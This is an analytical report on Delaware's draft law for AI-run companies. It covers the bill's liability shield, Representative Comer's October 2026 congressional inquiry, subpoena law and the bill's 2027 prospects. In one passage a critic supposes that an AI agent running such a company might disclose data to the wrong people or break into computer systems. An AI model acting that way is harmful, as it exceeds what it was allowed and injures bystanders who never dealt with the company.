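The AIC would protect victims better than an ordinary LLC in some ways. It would have to hold minimum capital and record its agent's actions, and courts would presume that it knew what the agent knew. Its public certificate would name its owner, which an LLC's certificate can leave out. But Delaware could impose the same duties on any LLC that lets an AI agent run its business, without creating a new type of entity.

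Under the AIC, victims would also lose a potential defendant. A human manager who defrauds a customer or carelessly injures someone can be personally liable, even when the company is liable too. An AI agent has no money of its own, so if software replaced the manager, the victim could recover only from the company, unless the member or someone else was also at fault.

Supporters replied that businesses were adopting AI agents anyway and that Delaware needed legal standards before the practice spread. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs the University of Delaware's centre for corporate governance, told WHYY that the state was the leading place to form companies and "would be irresponsible to ignore this". That is a good reason for Delaware to address the subject, but Hoffman could accept it and still want the state to amend its LLC law instead.

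### Who pays when the company has no money

Hoffman also worried about "outsourcing liability". The owner of an AIC would keep the profits from the AI agent's work, while other people could bear any losses beyond the company's assets. In the Coldline example in the previous section, the wholesaler could bear $350,000 of a $400,000 loss.

Patibanda-Sanchez rejected this description in the same Bloomberg Law article. "We're not trying to shield liability," she said, adding that the aim was to define where liability lands after "malfeasance or psychopathic behavior". Zeberkiewicz, however, told Spotlight Delaware that firms would have an incentive to join the sandbox because they could test an autonomous company "with a liability shield", in the newspaper's paraphrase, and he compared the AIC to any LLC. His account fits the draft bill better. The draft does define where liability lands, but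 in most cases it makes only the AIC liable.

The Fortune article answered that an AIC must hold capital and tell customers and suppliers what they are dealing with. A supplier that receives the warning can ask for payment in advance or a guarantee from the owner, but someone who never dealt with the AIC has no chance to do so. Kevin Bhimani, a software engineer at the University of Delaware, told Spotlight Delaware that an AI agent might disclose data to the wrong people or break into computer systems. The victims of such mistakes could easily be people who had never dealt with the company.

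Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez also wrote that only participants "that follow the rules" would have the shield. The draft is less strict. The exceptions in its liability section (§ 81-303) do not include failing to keep a log or to warn a customer, and under that section, failing to observe formalities is not enough by itself to make the member liable. Officials could remove the participant from the sandbox, but that would not compensate the victim.

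Two corporate-law commentators doubted the shield for opposite reasons. Lipton questioned whether it would protect owners as intended. Jenkins asked why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the AI system that turns on humanity in the Terminator films. If Lipton is right, victims would do better than Jenkins fears, but firms would have less reason to join the trial.

Courts outside Delaware might not honour the shield either, and The Innovation Attorney says scholars have begun to ask whether they would. Courts usually apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs, and the draft says that Delaware law governs the member's liability (§ 81-104). Customers and suppliers that receive the required warning also agree to bring disputes in Delaware. But a bystander injured in Pennsylvania would not have made that agreement and might sue there, and the judge would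 have to decide how far to follow Delaware's rule on companies with no human manager.

Christopher Bruner, a professor of business law at the University of Georgia, objected more broadly, telling WHYY that there was "no overarching regulatory plan" for the fallout from AI-run companies and questioning whether Delaware should push ahead. Patibanda-Sanchez had said in June that not knowing what would happen was "the whole reason to test it". That is a fair answer to uncertainty about how AI agents behave. It is less convincing on compensation, because legislators could decide before the trial who pays for accidents, for instance by making insurance compulsory.

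### Why a defendant does not require a shield

The argument for legal identity is that it gives victims someone to sue. This supports a registered name, a record of the AI agent's actions and a fund to pay claims. All of these would work just as well if the owner had to pay whatever the AIC could not, and victims would be better off because they could pursue two defendants.

The shield therefore needs its own justification, and the best one supporters have offered is Zeberkiewicz's point about incentives. Anyone can already get limited liability by forming an LLC. If the AIC offered less protection, few firms would choose it, and the state would learn little from the trial. This argument supports giving AIC owners about the same protection as LLC owners. It does not explain why the draft goes further and blocks claims that an adequately capitalised AIC was merely its owner's agent or tool.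 Officials could argue that the shield would otherwise have little effect, because courts might treat every AI agent as acting for its owner, but Patibanda-Sanchez and Nay did not make that argument in Fortune.

The shield could also make accidents more likely. *How to Count AIs* predicts that coherent AI entities will respond rationally to legal incentives such as liability. If that holds for an AIC's manager, the threat of a lawsuit might make the software careful, but only about losses the company could pay. The member chooses the AI agent and can change its abilities and training, and so has more control over the risk than anyone else. A member who stands to lose $50,000 has less reason to pay for a safer system than one who stands to lose $400,000.

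This arrangement fits poorly with Nay's earlier position. Gervais and Nay (2023) argued in a newspaper article that every law binding on people should, at a minimum, also bind AI. A person who negligently destroys a wholesaler's stock can lose savings and future earnings as well as the money in the business, whereas an AIC that did the same would lose its capital, and its owner could apply to start another.

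## What Comer's letter of 26 October asked for and what force it had

Comer chairs the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, which can investigate almost any subject. He announced an investigation the day he wrote to Meyer. The headline of his press release, which Targeted News Service carried on 27 October, gave the reasons as "Potential for Harm, Lack of Transparency".

### The requests and the deadline

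Comer gave Meyer two weeks, until 9 November, to provide:

- documents about the proposed AIC
- details of safety assessments
- details of industry's involvement in the plan

TechSpot reported these requests but did not say how far back they went. Requests going back to July 2025 would cover the months when the Secretary of State's group was working out the design, while requests starting in June 2026 would mostly cover the period after the draft was finished.

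The request for safety assessments was awkward for Delaware. The sandbox did not exist, so no firm had applied and there were no test plans to send. Any assessment would have had to cover the idea as a whole, and the AI Commission's 2025 report contained no findings about AI agents. If the state had no assessment, Comer could say that officials had drafted the law before studying its dangers. Supporters could reply that the trial was itself a way to study them, since its purpose was to give legislators evidence.

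Comer also wrote to only one of the offices involved, Meyer's. Meyer could tell the Secretary of State to hand over her department's papers, but he has no such control over legislators, who may hold their own drafts and correspondence about what would be a House bill.

### Whether owners could escape responsibility

Comer argued that the AIC would help owners and AI investors escape responsibility for harm. The House Oversight Committee said the protection would cover harm to "consumers, the public, and business partners".

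The June draft supports much of this, since an owner would normally lose only the money it had put into the AIC. The draft would also block some claims that a victim could bring against an LLC's owner. *Brave New World*, a post on the directors' and officers' liability blog The D&O Diary, therefore understates the protection when it describes it as "the same kind of limited liability" that owners of a traditional company have. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the protection seemed too generous and that its supporters had not justified it well enough, TechSpot reported.

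The draft contradicts the claim if "escape" means that nobody would be responsible. The AIC would owe the full debt, and its owner would lose protection in cases such as fraud.

Comer's argument is stronger for the public than for the other two groups in the press release, because the public would not get the warning that business partners receive. Consumers might not get it either if an AIC's faulty product reached them through a shop or restaurant.

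His reference to AI investors is harder to match to the text. The shield protects the AIC's single member. An AI developer could benefit by setting up a Delaware subsidiary to be that member, which would put two companies between the developer's shareholders and any claim. But those shareholders already have limited liability, so the added layer of protection would matter more to the business that runs the AI agent than to its shareholders.

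### Whether the AIC invites abuse

Suppose a firm with few assets owns an AIC and gives it only the minimum capital. The AI agent takes on profitable but risky work and pays the profits to the firm each month. Two years later, an accident causes a loss many times larger than the AIC's remaining cash, and the firm keeps the profits it has received.

The draft would not clearly prevent this. An AIC that paid out cash while a serious claim was approaching could fail the capital test, which counts possible future debts. But an unexpected accident would not show up in the accounts beforehand. The Secretary of State could reduce the danger by setting a high minimum.

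Officials could also reject an applicant with a history of fraud, or refuse to admit the same firm a second time. A dishonest business might prefer an ordinary LLC, since forming one requires no committee's approval.

The text therefore shows how someone could abuse an AIC, but it does not support a prediction that many people would. The documents Comer requested could help if they included a proposed minimum capital figure or an analysis of likely accidents, but they could not show how strictly the committee would choose applicants, because it did not yet exist.

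### Whether undisclosed interests shaped the rules

Comer also suggested that undisclosed interests might be seeking rules that favoured them. The draft bill does not show whether this is true, because bills do not record who proposed each clause.

Norm Ai's involvement was public. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*, for example, reported that the company was leading the partnership with the Secretary of State's office.

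The state had not disclosed the terms of that partnership, the names of the West Coast firms said to be eager to take part, or the members of the Secretary's design group. None of this is evidence of improper influence. Officials often consult businesses before writing a business law, and Delaware has long relied for its company statute on lawyers whose clients use it.

The details Comer requested about industry involvement could settle much of the question. A contract would show whether Norm Ai received or paid money. Successive drafts with comments would show who proposed the clause that blocks agency claims against the owner, and a list of meetings would identify the West Coast firms. The confidentiality rule in the June draft did not prevent officials from releasing these papers, because it was not law.

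### A request, not a subpoena

A chairman's letter is a request for cooperation. Meyer would face no federal penalty whether he sent everything, sent a selection, offered a briefing or did not reply. If he answered, he would have to be truthful, because a knowingly false statement to a congressional investigation can be a crime even when the answer is voluntary.

Letters of this kind sometimes work. In an investigation of insider trading on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, Comer wrote to company heads asking for documents, and the House Oversight Committee later reported that the investigation had obtained nearly 1,700 pages. Congress's letters about AI had achieved less. In August 2026 The Next Web counted two letters from senators and three from House members after a series of incidents at AI companies, and found that they had led to no hearing, subpoena or rule.

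A subpoena is a legal order to testify or produce records. House rules allow committees to issue them, and the Oversight Committee lets its chairman do so without a vote. The case of the investor Leon Black shows how a voluntary inquiry can become compulsory:

1. Black agreed to a voluntary interview with the committee.
2. During the interview, Comer gave him two subpoenas, one of which ordered him to return for a deposition on 16 July 2026, as the House Oversight Committee announced.
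3. Black did not comply with either subpoena. Members of both parties on the committee voted to recommend holding him in contempt of Congress.
4. The full House approved the contempt resolution by unanimous consent, according to the House Oversight Committee.

Contempt of Congress is a misdemeanour that carries up to a year in prison. The House cannot prosecute anyone itself, so it refers the case to the Justice Department, which may decline to bring charges. The House can also ask a federal court to order compliance, which can take years. Comer had taken none of these steps against Meyer when he wrote on 26 October.

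### Why the possible federal law matters

Congress has no general power to investigate people or governments simply to expose them. The Supreme Court held in McGrain v. Daugherty (1927) that each chamber can compel evidence because it needs information to make laws. The Court repeated in Trump v. Mazars (2020) that a congressional subpoena must serve a valid legislative purpose. A chairman can ask for documents without proving such a purpose, but a court will enforce a subpoena only if it serves one.

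Comer warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives, TechSpot reported. This gave him a plausible legislative purpose, because companies formed in Delaware do business across the country and the Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between states. Congress could, for instance, require a human being or an ordinary company to answer for any AI agent that makes contracts across state lines. The Court in McGrain asked only whether Congress could legislate on the subject, so Comer did not need to have a bill ready.

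Other members of Congress were also looking at state AI rules. The House Science Committee reported that two of its chairmen had asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits and investigates for Congress, to review federal and state laws on AI. Their request is some evidence that Congress might pass a federal law, although they did not ask specifically about Delaware's plan.

The purpose fits some of Comer's requests better than others. Congress would plainly want safety assessments before deciding whether to restrict AI-run companies. Delaware could argue that its officials' meetings with companies concern state ethics and lobbying, which the state should police. Comer could answer that Congress needs to know whether a state wrote its rules to protect the public or to please an industry. Courts usually defer to Congress on such questions, so Delaware's objection alone would probably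 not defeat a subpoena.

The warning also put political pressure on Delaware. A federal law could leave few people able to use the AIC after the state had spent two years designing it. But such a law would have to pass both chambers of Congress and get the president's signature. The letter did not prevent Delaware's legislators from introducing or passing their own bill.

### Whether a committee can compel a governor

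The Supreme Court has never decided whether a House committee can force a sitting governor to hand over state records. Comer could point out that the federal contempt statute applies to "every person" Congress summons and makes no exception for governors. He could add that Congress needs to know what states are doing to decide whether to override them.

Meyer could rely on the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. In Printz v. United States (1997), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not order local sheriffs to carry out background checks on gun buyers. A subpoena for Delaware's papers would also be an order to state officials. But Printz concerned a duty to run a federal programme, and the Court left open whether Congress may require states merely to provide information, which is the question a dispute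 over the AIC papers would raise.

Mazars might help Meyer a little. In that case, House committees had sought President Trump's financial records from his banks and accountants, and the Supreme Court told judges to examine such subpoenas with special care because Congress and the president are rivals. A governor could ask for similar care on behalf of a state. But the Court's reasoning was about the branches of the federal government, so a judge might decline to extend it to states.

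The nearest precedent dates from 1960, when a House Judiciary subcommittee subpoenaed records of the Port of New York Authority, an agency that New York and New Jersey ran together. Its director, Austin Tobin, produced some papers but withheld internal ones on the instructions of both governors. The House held him in contempt, and a federal judge convicted him in 1961. An appeals court overturned the conviction the next year because it found that the House had not authorised the subcommittee to demand so much. It did not rule on the rights of the two states.

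Delaware's constitutional position is stronger than Tobin's in one way. The Port Authority existed under an agreement between two states that Congress had approved, and the subcommittee was considering whether Congress should change its terms. Delaware doesn't need Congress's approval to write its own company law. The judges in 1962 avoided the constitutional question, but a court might find that harder now because House rules give the Oversight Committee very broad authority to investigate.

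### What happened to earlier requests to governors

Comer's committee often writes to governors. On 3 September 2025 it sent letters to the Democratic governors and the health commissioners of seven states, according to a House Oversight Committee list. In March 2026 it wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom of California about fraud in hospice programmes, according to the committee. It has also questioned the governors of Illinois, Minnesota and New York in person about immigration, which its *Oversight End of Year 2025* (2025) lists among the year's achievements.

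Minnesota received two rounds of requests for records. In September 2024 Virginia Foxx, the Republican who then chaired the House Education Committee, subpoenaed Governor Tim Walz over the theft of federal money meant for children's meals. That Congress ended in January 2025 without a vote to hold him in contempt, and no court decided whether he had to comply.

Comer opened his own inquiry into fraud in Minnesota's social programmes late in 2025 and asked Walz for documents. The resulting report, *The Cost of Doing Nothing*, blamed Walz and the state's attorney general. According to the House Oversight Committee, Comer also urged President Trump's anti-fraud task force to examine the programmes and wrote to Vice President JD Vance about the matter on 8 June 2026.

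So the committee could publish damaging findings and involve the federal government without winning a court case against a governor. Those methods suited Minnesota better than they would Delaware. The Minnesota programmes had spent federal money, which gave federal investigators a direct reason to step in, and people had already stolen some of it. The AIC plan had no known federal funding, and no AIC had yet harmed anyone.

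Comer also had little time. His deadline of 9 November fell 55 days before the Congress ended on 3 January 2027. Any House subpoena would then lapse, and the Democrats, who had won the midterm elections, would take over the House Oversight Committee. By 26 November the committee's press page listed eight newer announcements, none about Delaware.

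## How the governor, legislators and corporate-law officials answered

The governor's office gave the only known official answer to Comer's letter. It told the technology news site Ars Technica that it was reviewing the letter. TechSpot paraphrased this answer in a report on 28 October, two days after Comer wrote.

Meyer still had twelve days to reply, so the answer reveals little about his intentions. His office did not address any of the main questions: who should pay for harm, whether anyone had assessed the plan's safety, which companies had helped shape it, and whether Congress should interfere in a state's company law.

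Delaware Public Media, the state's public broadcaster, reported on the inquiry on 30 October. Meyer may have said more on its programme *Ask Gov. Meyer* or to other reporters, and the other officials may have said more too, so the lack of other known statements does not mean that anyone refused to comment. Comer had asked only Meyer to reply.

### The Secretary of State and the company lawyers

Patibanda-Sanchez is not known to have responded, although Comer's questions about industry involve her department more than any other. She had partly answered the question about liability in a July article in Fortune, but not for losses larger than an AIC's capital.

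She had always been open about wanting to attract AI companies. "If you're building something game-changing, Delaware is where you want to be," she said in the governor's 2025 press release on the sandbox, published by Delaware News. Meetings with such companies would be a normal part of that effort. Her department refused in September to discuss its terms with Norm Ai, so the inquiry did not cause that refusal.

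Neither Zeberkiewicz, the bill's principal drafter, nor the state bar association is known to have responded, and the association is not known to have taken a position on the draft. Zeberkiewicz could explain why the draft blocks agency and instrumentality claims against the owner. Of the draft's clauses, that one best supports Comer's complaint about liability.

### Legislators and the AI Commission

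Griffith and Hansen, the two Democratic legislators most closely involved, are not known to have answered Comer either. Griffith would be the more useful witness on safety assessments because she chairs the AI Commission. If the Commission has studied the risks of AI agents since its 2025 report, its next annual report would be an obvious place for the results. That report would appear about six weeks after Comer's deadline if the Commission follows last year's schedule.

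Pettyjohn, a Republican legislator, said in the 2025 press release that the sandbox "keeps us at the forefront of innovation". He is not known to have said whether he shares Comer's concerns. He could share them without contradicting himself, because he praised the idea of a sandbox, not the June draft.

No Delaware official is known to have responded to the letter by arguing that Congress should leave company law to the states, though members of either party could make that argument.

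### The 9 November deadline

As of late November 2026, there was no known public reply to Comer, or any known announcement from Delaware or the House Oversight Committee about what happened at the deadline. Meyer may have sent documents privately, asked for more time, offered a briefing or let the date pass. The committee's silence does not show which, because it has no duty to announce that it has received documents or agreed to an extension.

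Meyer could easily have met part of the request by sending the June draft, HJR 7 and the Commission's annual reports, which were already public. This would have shown some cooperation without revealing anything new. The committee would have learned much more from contracts with Norm Ai, lists of meetings and earlier drafts. Some of those drafts may contain legal advice, which the state could try to withhold as privileged. Congressional committees generally say they do not have to accept that privilege, so a partial reply could have led to further negotiation.

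Members of the public can request any written reply from the state under FOIA. An agency has 15 business days to release a record, refuse, or explain why it needs longer. Someone who applied on 10 November, the day after the deadline, might not have received a first response until early December. Requesting Griffith's or Hansen's correspondence would probably produce less, because FOIA exempts emails that legislators send or receive.

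The midterm elections were six days before the deadline, so Meyer probably knew by then that Comer would lose the chairmanship in January. The incoming chairman is Robert Garcia, a California Democrat. On 18 November, Sprunt (2026) reported in *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records* that Garcia had written to people including Donald Trump Jr. and Jared Kushner ahead of planned investigations.

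Garcia might share Comer's worry that owners could escape liability, and he could send Delaware his own request. But his first letters suggest that he has other priorities. Meyer therefore had a reason to delay, though there is no evidence that he did.

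## Whether the timetable, openness or design changed after the letter

In early December 2026, the AIC plan looked the same as it had before Comer's letter. Officials had had few occasions to show a change, because less than six weeks had passed and Delaware's legislature had been out of regular session throughout.

| | Before 26 October 2026 | Latest evidence | Visible change |
|---|---|---|---|
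| Timetable | Introduction likely in 2027 (Spotlight Delaware, 30 June) | Draft not yet introduced (Quinn, 19 November) | None |
| Openness | Draft exempts sandbox firms' records from FOIA (2 June) | Exemption still in the draft (Quinn, 19 November); no newly released state papers known (early December) | None |
| Design | Draft of 2 June | No revised draft publicly known (early December) | None |

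### The 2027 date is older than the letter

On 30 June 2026, Spotlight Delaware reported that the bill was likely to reach the General Assembly in 2027. Jenkins repeated the forecast in his blog post of 8 July. Comer wrote his letter almost four months after the first report, so it cannot have caused the wait until 2027.

The news on 19 November that the draft was still waiting does not show a delay either, because Delaware's regular session runs from the second Tuesday in January to 30 June. Supporters who planned to introduce the bill in 2027 had no reason to introduce it in November, regardless of the congressional inquiry.

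It is less clear why officials waited until after the 2026 session, and none is known to have explained the decision. The Delaware House of Representatives draft is time-stamped 6:40 p.m. on 2 June, four weeks before the session ended and five months after the date the governor's office had given for legislation. HJR 7 had passed both chambers within a week at the end of June 2025, so four weeks could have been enough. But HJR 7 only ordered work on a sandbox, while the draft contains 36 pages of new law and needs a three-fifths vote.

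### What a new General Assembly means for the draft

The AIC draft's heading assigns it to the 153rd General Assembly, which Open States dates to 2025 and 2026. Delaware elects a new General Assembly every two years, and any bill that has not passed by the end of that term expires. The draft had no bill number and was not on a committee's agenda, so it had no legislative progress to lose when the 153rd ended. Supporters can file the same text under a new heading once they find a sponsor.

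The 154th General Assembly convenes on 12 January 2027. Delaware legislators can file bills before a session opens, so a new version could appear earlier.

A later start would not shorten the trial, because the draft's deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law. If Meyer signed it on 1 July 2027, for example, the programme would have to open by 1 January 2028. If it opened on that day, the sandbox and the law would both end on 1 July 2030. A firm would need its registration number by 1 July 2028 to get the full 24 months of testing.

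### The bill's prospects in 2027

Before the November 2026 election, Democrats held 27 of the 41 House seats and 15 of the 21 Senate seats in the 153rd General Assembly. The three-fifths rule requires 25 votes in the House and 13 in the Senate, so Democrats could have passed the bill without Republican votes, but with only two votes to spare in each chamber.

Comer's letter could still affect the bill. HJR 7 passed unanimously with sponsors from both parties, and some Republicans may support the bill for the same reasons. Others can now cite an objection from a senior Republican in Congress. If every Republican voted no and the seat counts had not changed, losing three Democratic votes in either chamber would defeat the bill. Sponsors might then have to change the liability rules to win votes, even without another letter from Comer.

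Griffith could have a large say over the bill in committee. She chaired the House Judiciary Committee and belonged to the committees on economic development, technology and revenue, according to the letterhead of her December 2025 report, and the bill could plausibly go to any of the four. She may not keep all of these seats, because House leaders reassign committee seats in each new General Assembly.

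A bill still looks likely to be introduced in 2027, since Romer expected it and neither the governor nor any sponsor of HJR 7 is known to have withdrawn support. Whether it would pass is harder to predict, because legislators voted in 2025 only to explore an idea and have not yet had to vote on who pays when an AI-run company causes harm.

### Openness

The FOIA exemption was still in the draft on 19 November, when Quinn described it in the technology news site Technical.ly. Her article linked to the June draft, which shows that this was still the current public version. The article does not show whether officials had reconsidered the exemption since the letter and decided to keep it.

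The link led to a copy on Spotlight Delaware's website. When members introduce a bill, the General Assembly publishes it on its own site with the sponsors' names. Introducing the plan would therefore make it more open even if its text stayed the same, and a committee hearing would let the public question the sponsors.

Before the letter, the state had published HJR 7, the names of the Sandbox Subcommittee's members and the AI Commission's annual reports. It is not known to have since published any earlier drafts, safety assessments or lists of industry contacts, and no new meeting records that address Comer's questions are known.

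The commission's meeting schedule may explain part of this. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission had scheduled its last regular meeting of 2026 for 23 October, three days before Comer wrote. It can meet at other times, as it did in June, but it had no regular meeting left that year to discuss the letter in public. The minutes for 23 October could still show what members were planning just before the inquiry began.

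The plan's origin is still unclear. In June, Spotlight Delaware could not tell whether a large company or lobbying group had asked the state for an AI testing ground. Comer requested details of industry involvement, which covers much the same question, but no public document contains the answer. Norm Ai's role is not a new disclosure, since Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez announced the partnership in July.

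Opponents who want a more open trial would also have to address the draft's rulemaking powers, which removing the FOIA exemption would leave in place. Delaware agencies normally have to give notice of a new regulation and take public comments before adopting it. The draft exempts the Sandbox Committee's rules from that procedure (§ 8004(b)). The committee would probably still have to vote in an open meeting, but the Secretary of State, as Administrator, could issue 60-day emergency rules on her own.

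### Design

No revised draft is publicly known, so there is no visible change to the AIC's liability shield, its funding rules, the amount of human oversight or who can apply. Zeberkiewicz, the Secretary of State's staff or the legislature's lawyers may have rewritten parts of the bill in private. Drafters often do this between sessions, and the public normally sees the result only when a sponsor files the bill.

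Four comparisons with the June draft would show whether a new version answers the main criticisms:

- **Liability:** whether an adequately capitalised AIC would still protect its member from agency and instrumentality claims.
- **Funding:** whether the bill sets a minimum capital amount or makes insurance compulsory, instead of leaving the minimum to the Secretary of State.
- **Human oversight:** whether a person must approve large or dangerous transactions before the AI agent carries them out.
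- **Eligibility:** whether the bill excludes any risky business besides banking.

The June draft lets officials tighten much of the trial later, so an unchanged bill would not prove that they had ignored the criticism. They could set a high capital minimum, attach conditions to approvals, demand more disclosures to customers (§ 8008(b)) and add requirements for applicants (§ 8005(b)(3)). They could also relax these requirements without asking the legislature, so critics might reasonably insist on having them in the statute.

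If the new version contained stricter rules, it would be hard to know whether Comer was responsible. Hoffman and other law professors had criticised the plan before Comer wrote, so a stricter liability rule could be a response to them or to him. A newly published safety assessment would be stronger evidence of Comer's influence, since he had specifically asked for one. A sponsor could also say that the inquiry had prompted a change.

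### What happens to the request when Congress changes hands

Democrats take control of the House on 3 January 2027, nine days before Delaware's legislature convenes. Comer will therefore probably lose his power as chairman before the legislature debates the bill.

His letter was a voluntary request, so it has no legal force that could expire. But the House adopts rules and appoints committees anew every two years, and the next Oversight Committee has no duty to pursue the last one's letters. In practice the request would lapse unless the new chairman renewed it.

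Any documents Delaware had already sent would remain House records, and the new committee could use them. So a reply in November could help a later inquiry even if Comer did nothing with it.

Comer could also keep requesting documents while in the minority, though he could no longer issue a subpoena. He did something similar in 2022, when he was the committee's senior Republican and asked the Treasury Department for bank reports on President Biden's family. He repeated the request when he became chairman in January 2023. Delaware could more safely ignore his requests in 2027, unless Republicans seemed likely to win back the House.

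In early December the chairman had about four weeks left in the role. He could issue a subpoena, but Meyer could object, and the House would have little chance to vote on contempt before the subpoena lapsed. A report criticising the plan would be easier to finish. House rules also require each committee to report on its activities by 2 January, and the activities report might show whether Delaware had sent anything.

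### Whether Democrats will take up the matter

Garcia is not known to have said anything about Delaware's plan, and his first letters after the election concerned other matters. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects lawmakers' statements about the technology investigations they want. All four of its entries for 23 November concern the chipmaker Nvidia, which had just reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. In those entries, Garcia objects to President Trump's part in the decision.

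Garcia also has less political reason than Comer to challenge Meyer, a fellow Democrat. He could still take an interest if an AIC harmed people outside Delaware or if evidence emerged that a company had written the rules for its own benefit.

Some Democrats in Congress share Comer's concern about liability. In October 2026, a House Democrat released a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a plan for dealing with "catastrophic" AI risks. Law360's summary of the two proposals does not mention Delaware.

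A federal law of that kind could weaken the AIC's liability shield without mentioning it. The shield protects the company's member, which may be a different business from the AI agent's developer. In the earlier Coldline example, the wholesaler could sue the developer for the $350,000 that Coldline could not pay, if the new law covered that kind of loss. If the member had developed the agent, the wholesaler could sue the member as the developer, and Delaware company law could not block a claim that Congress had created.
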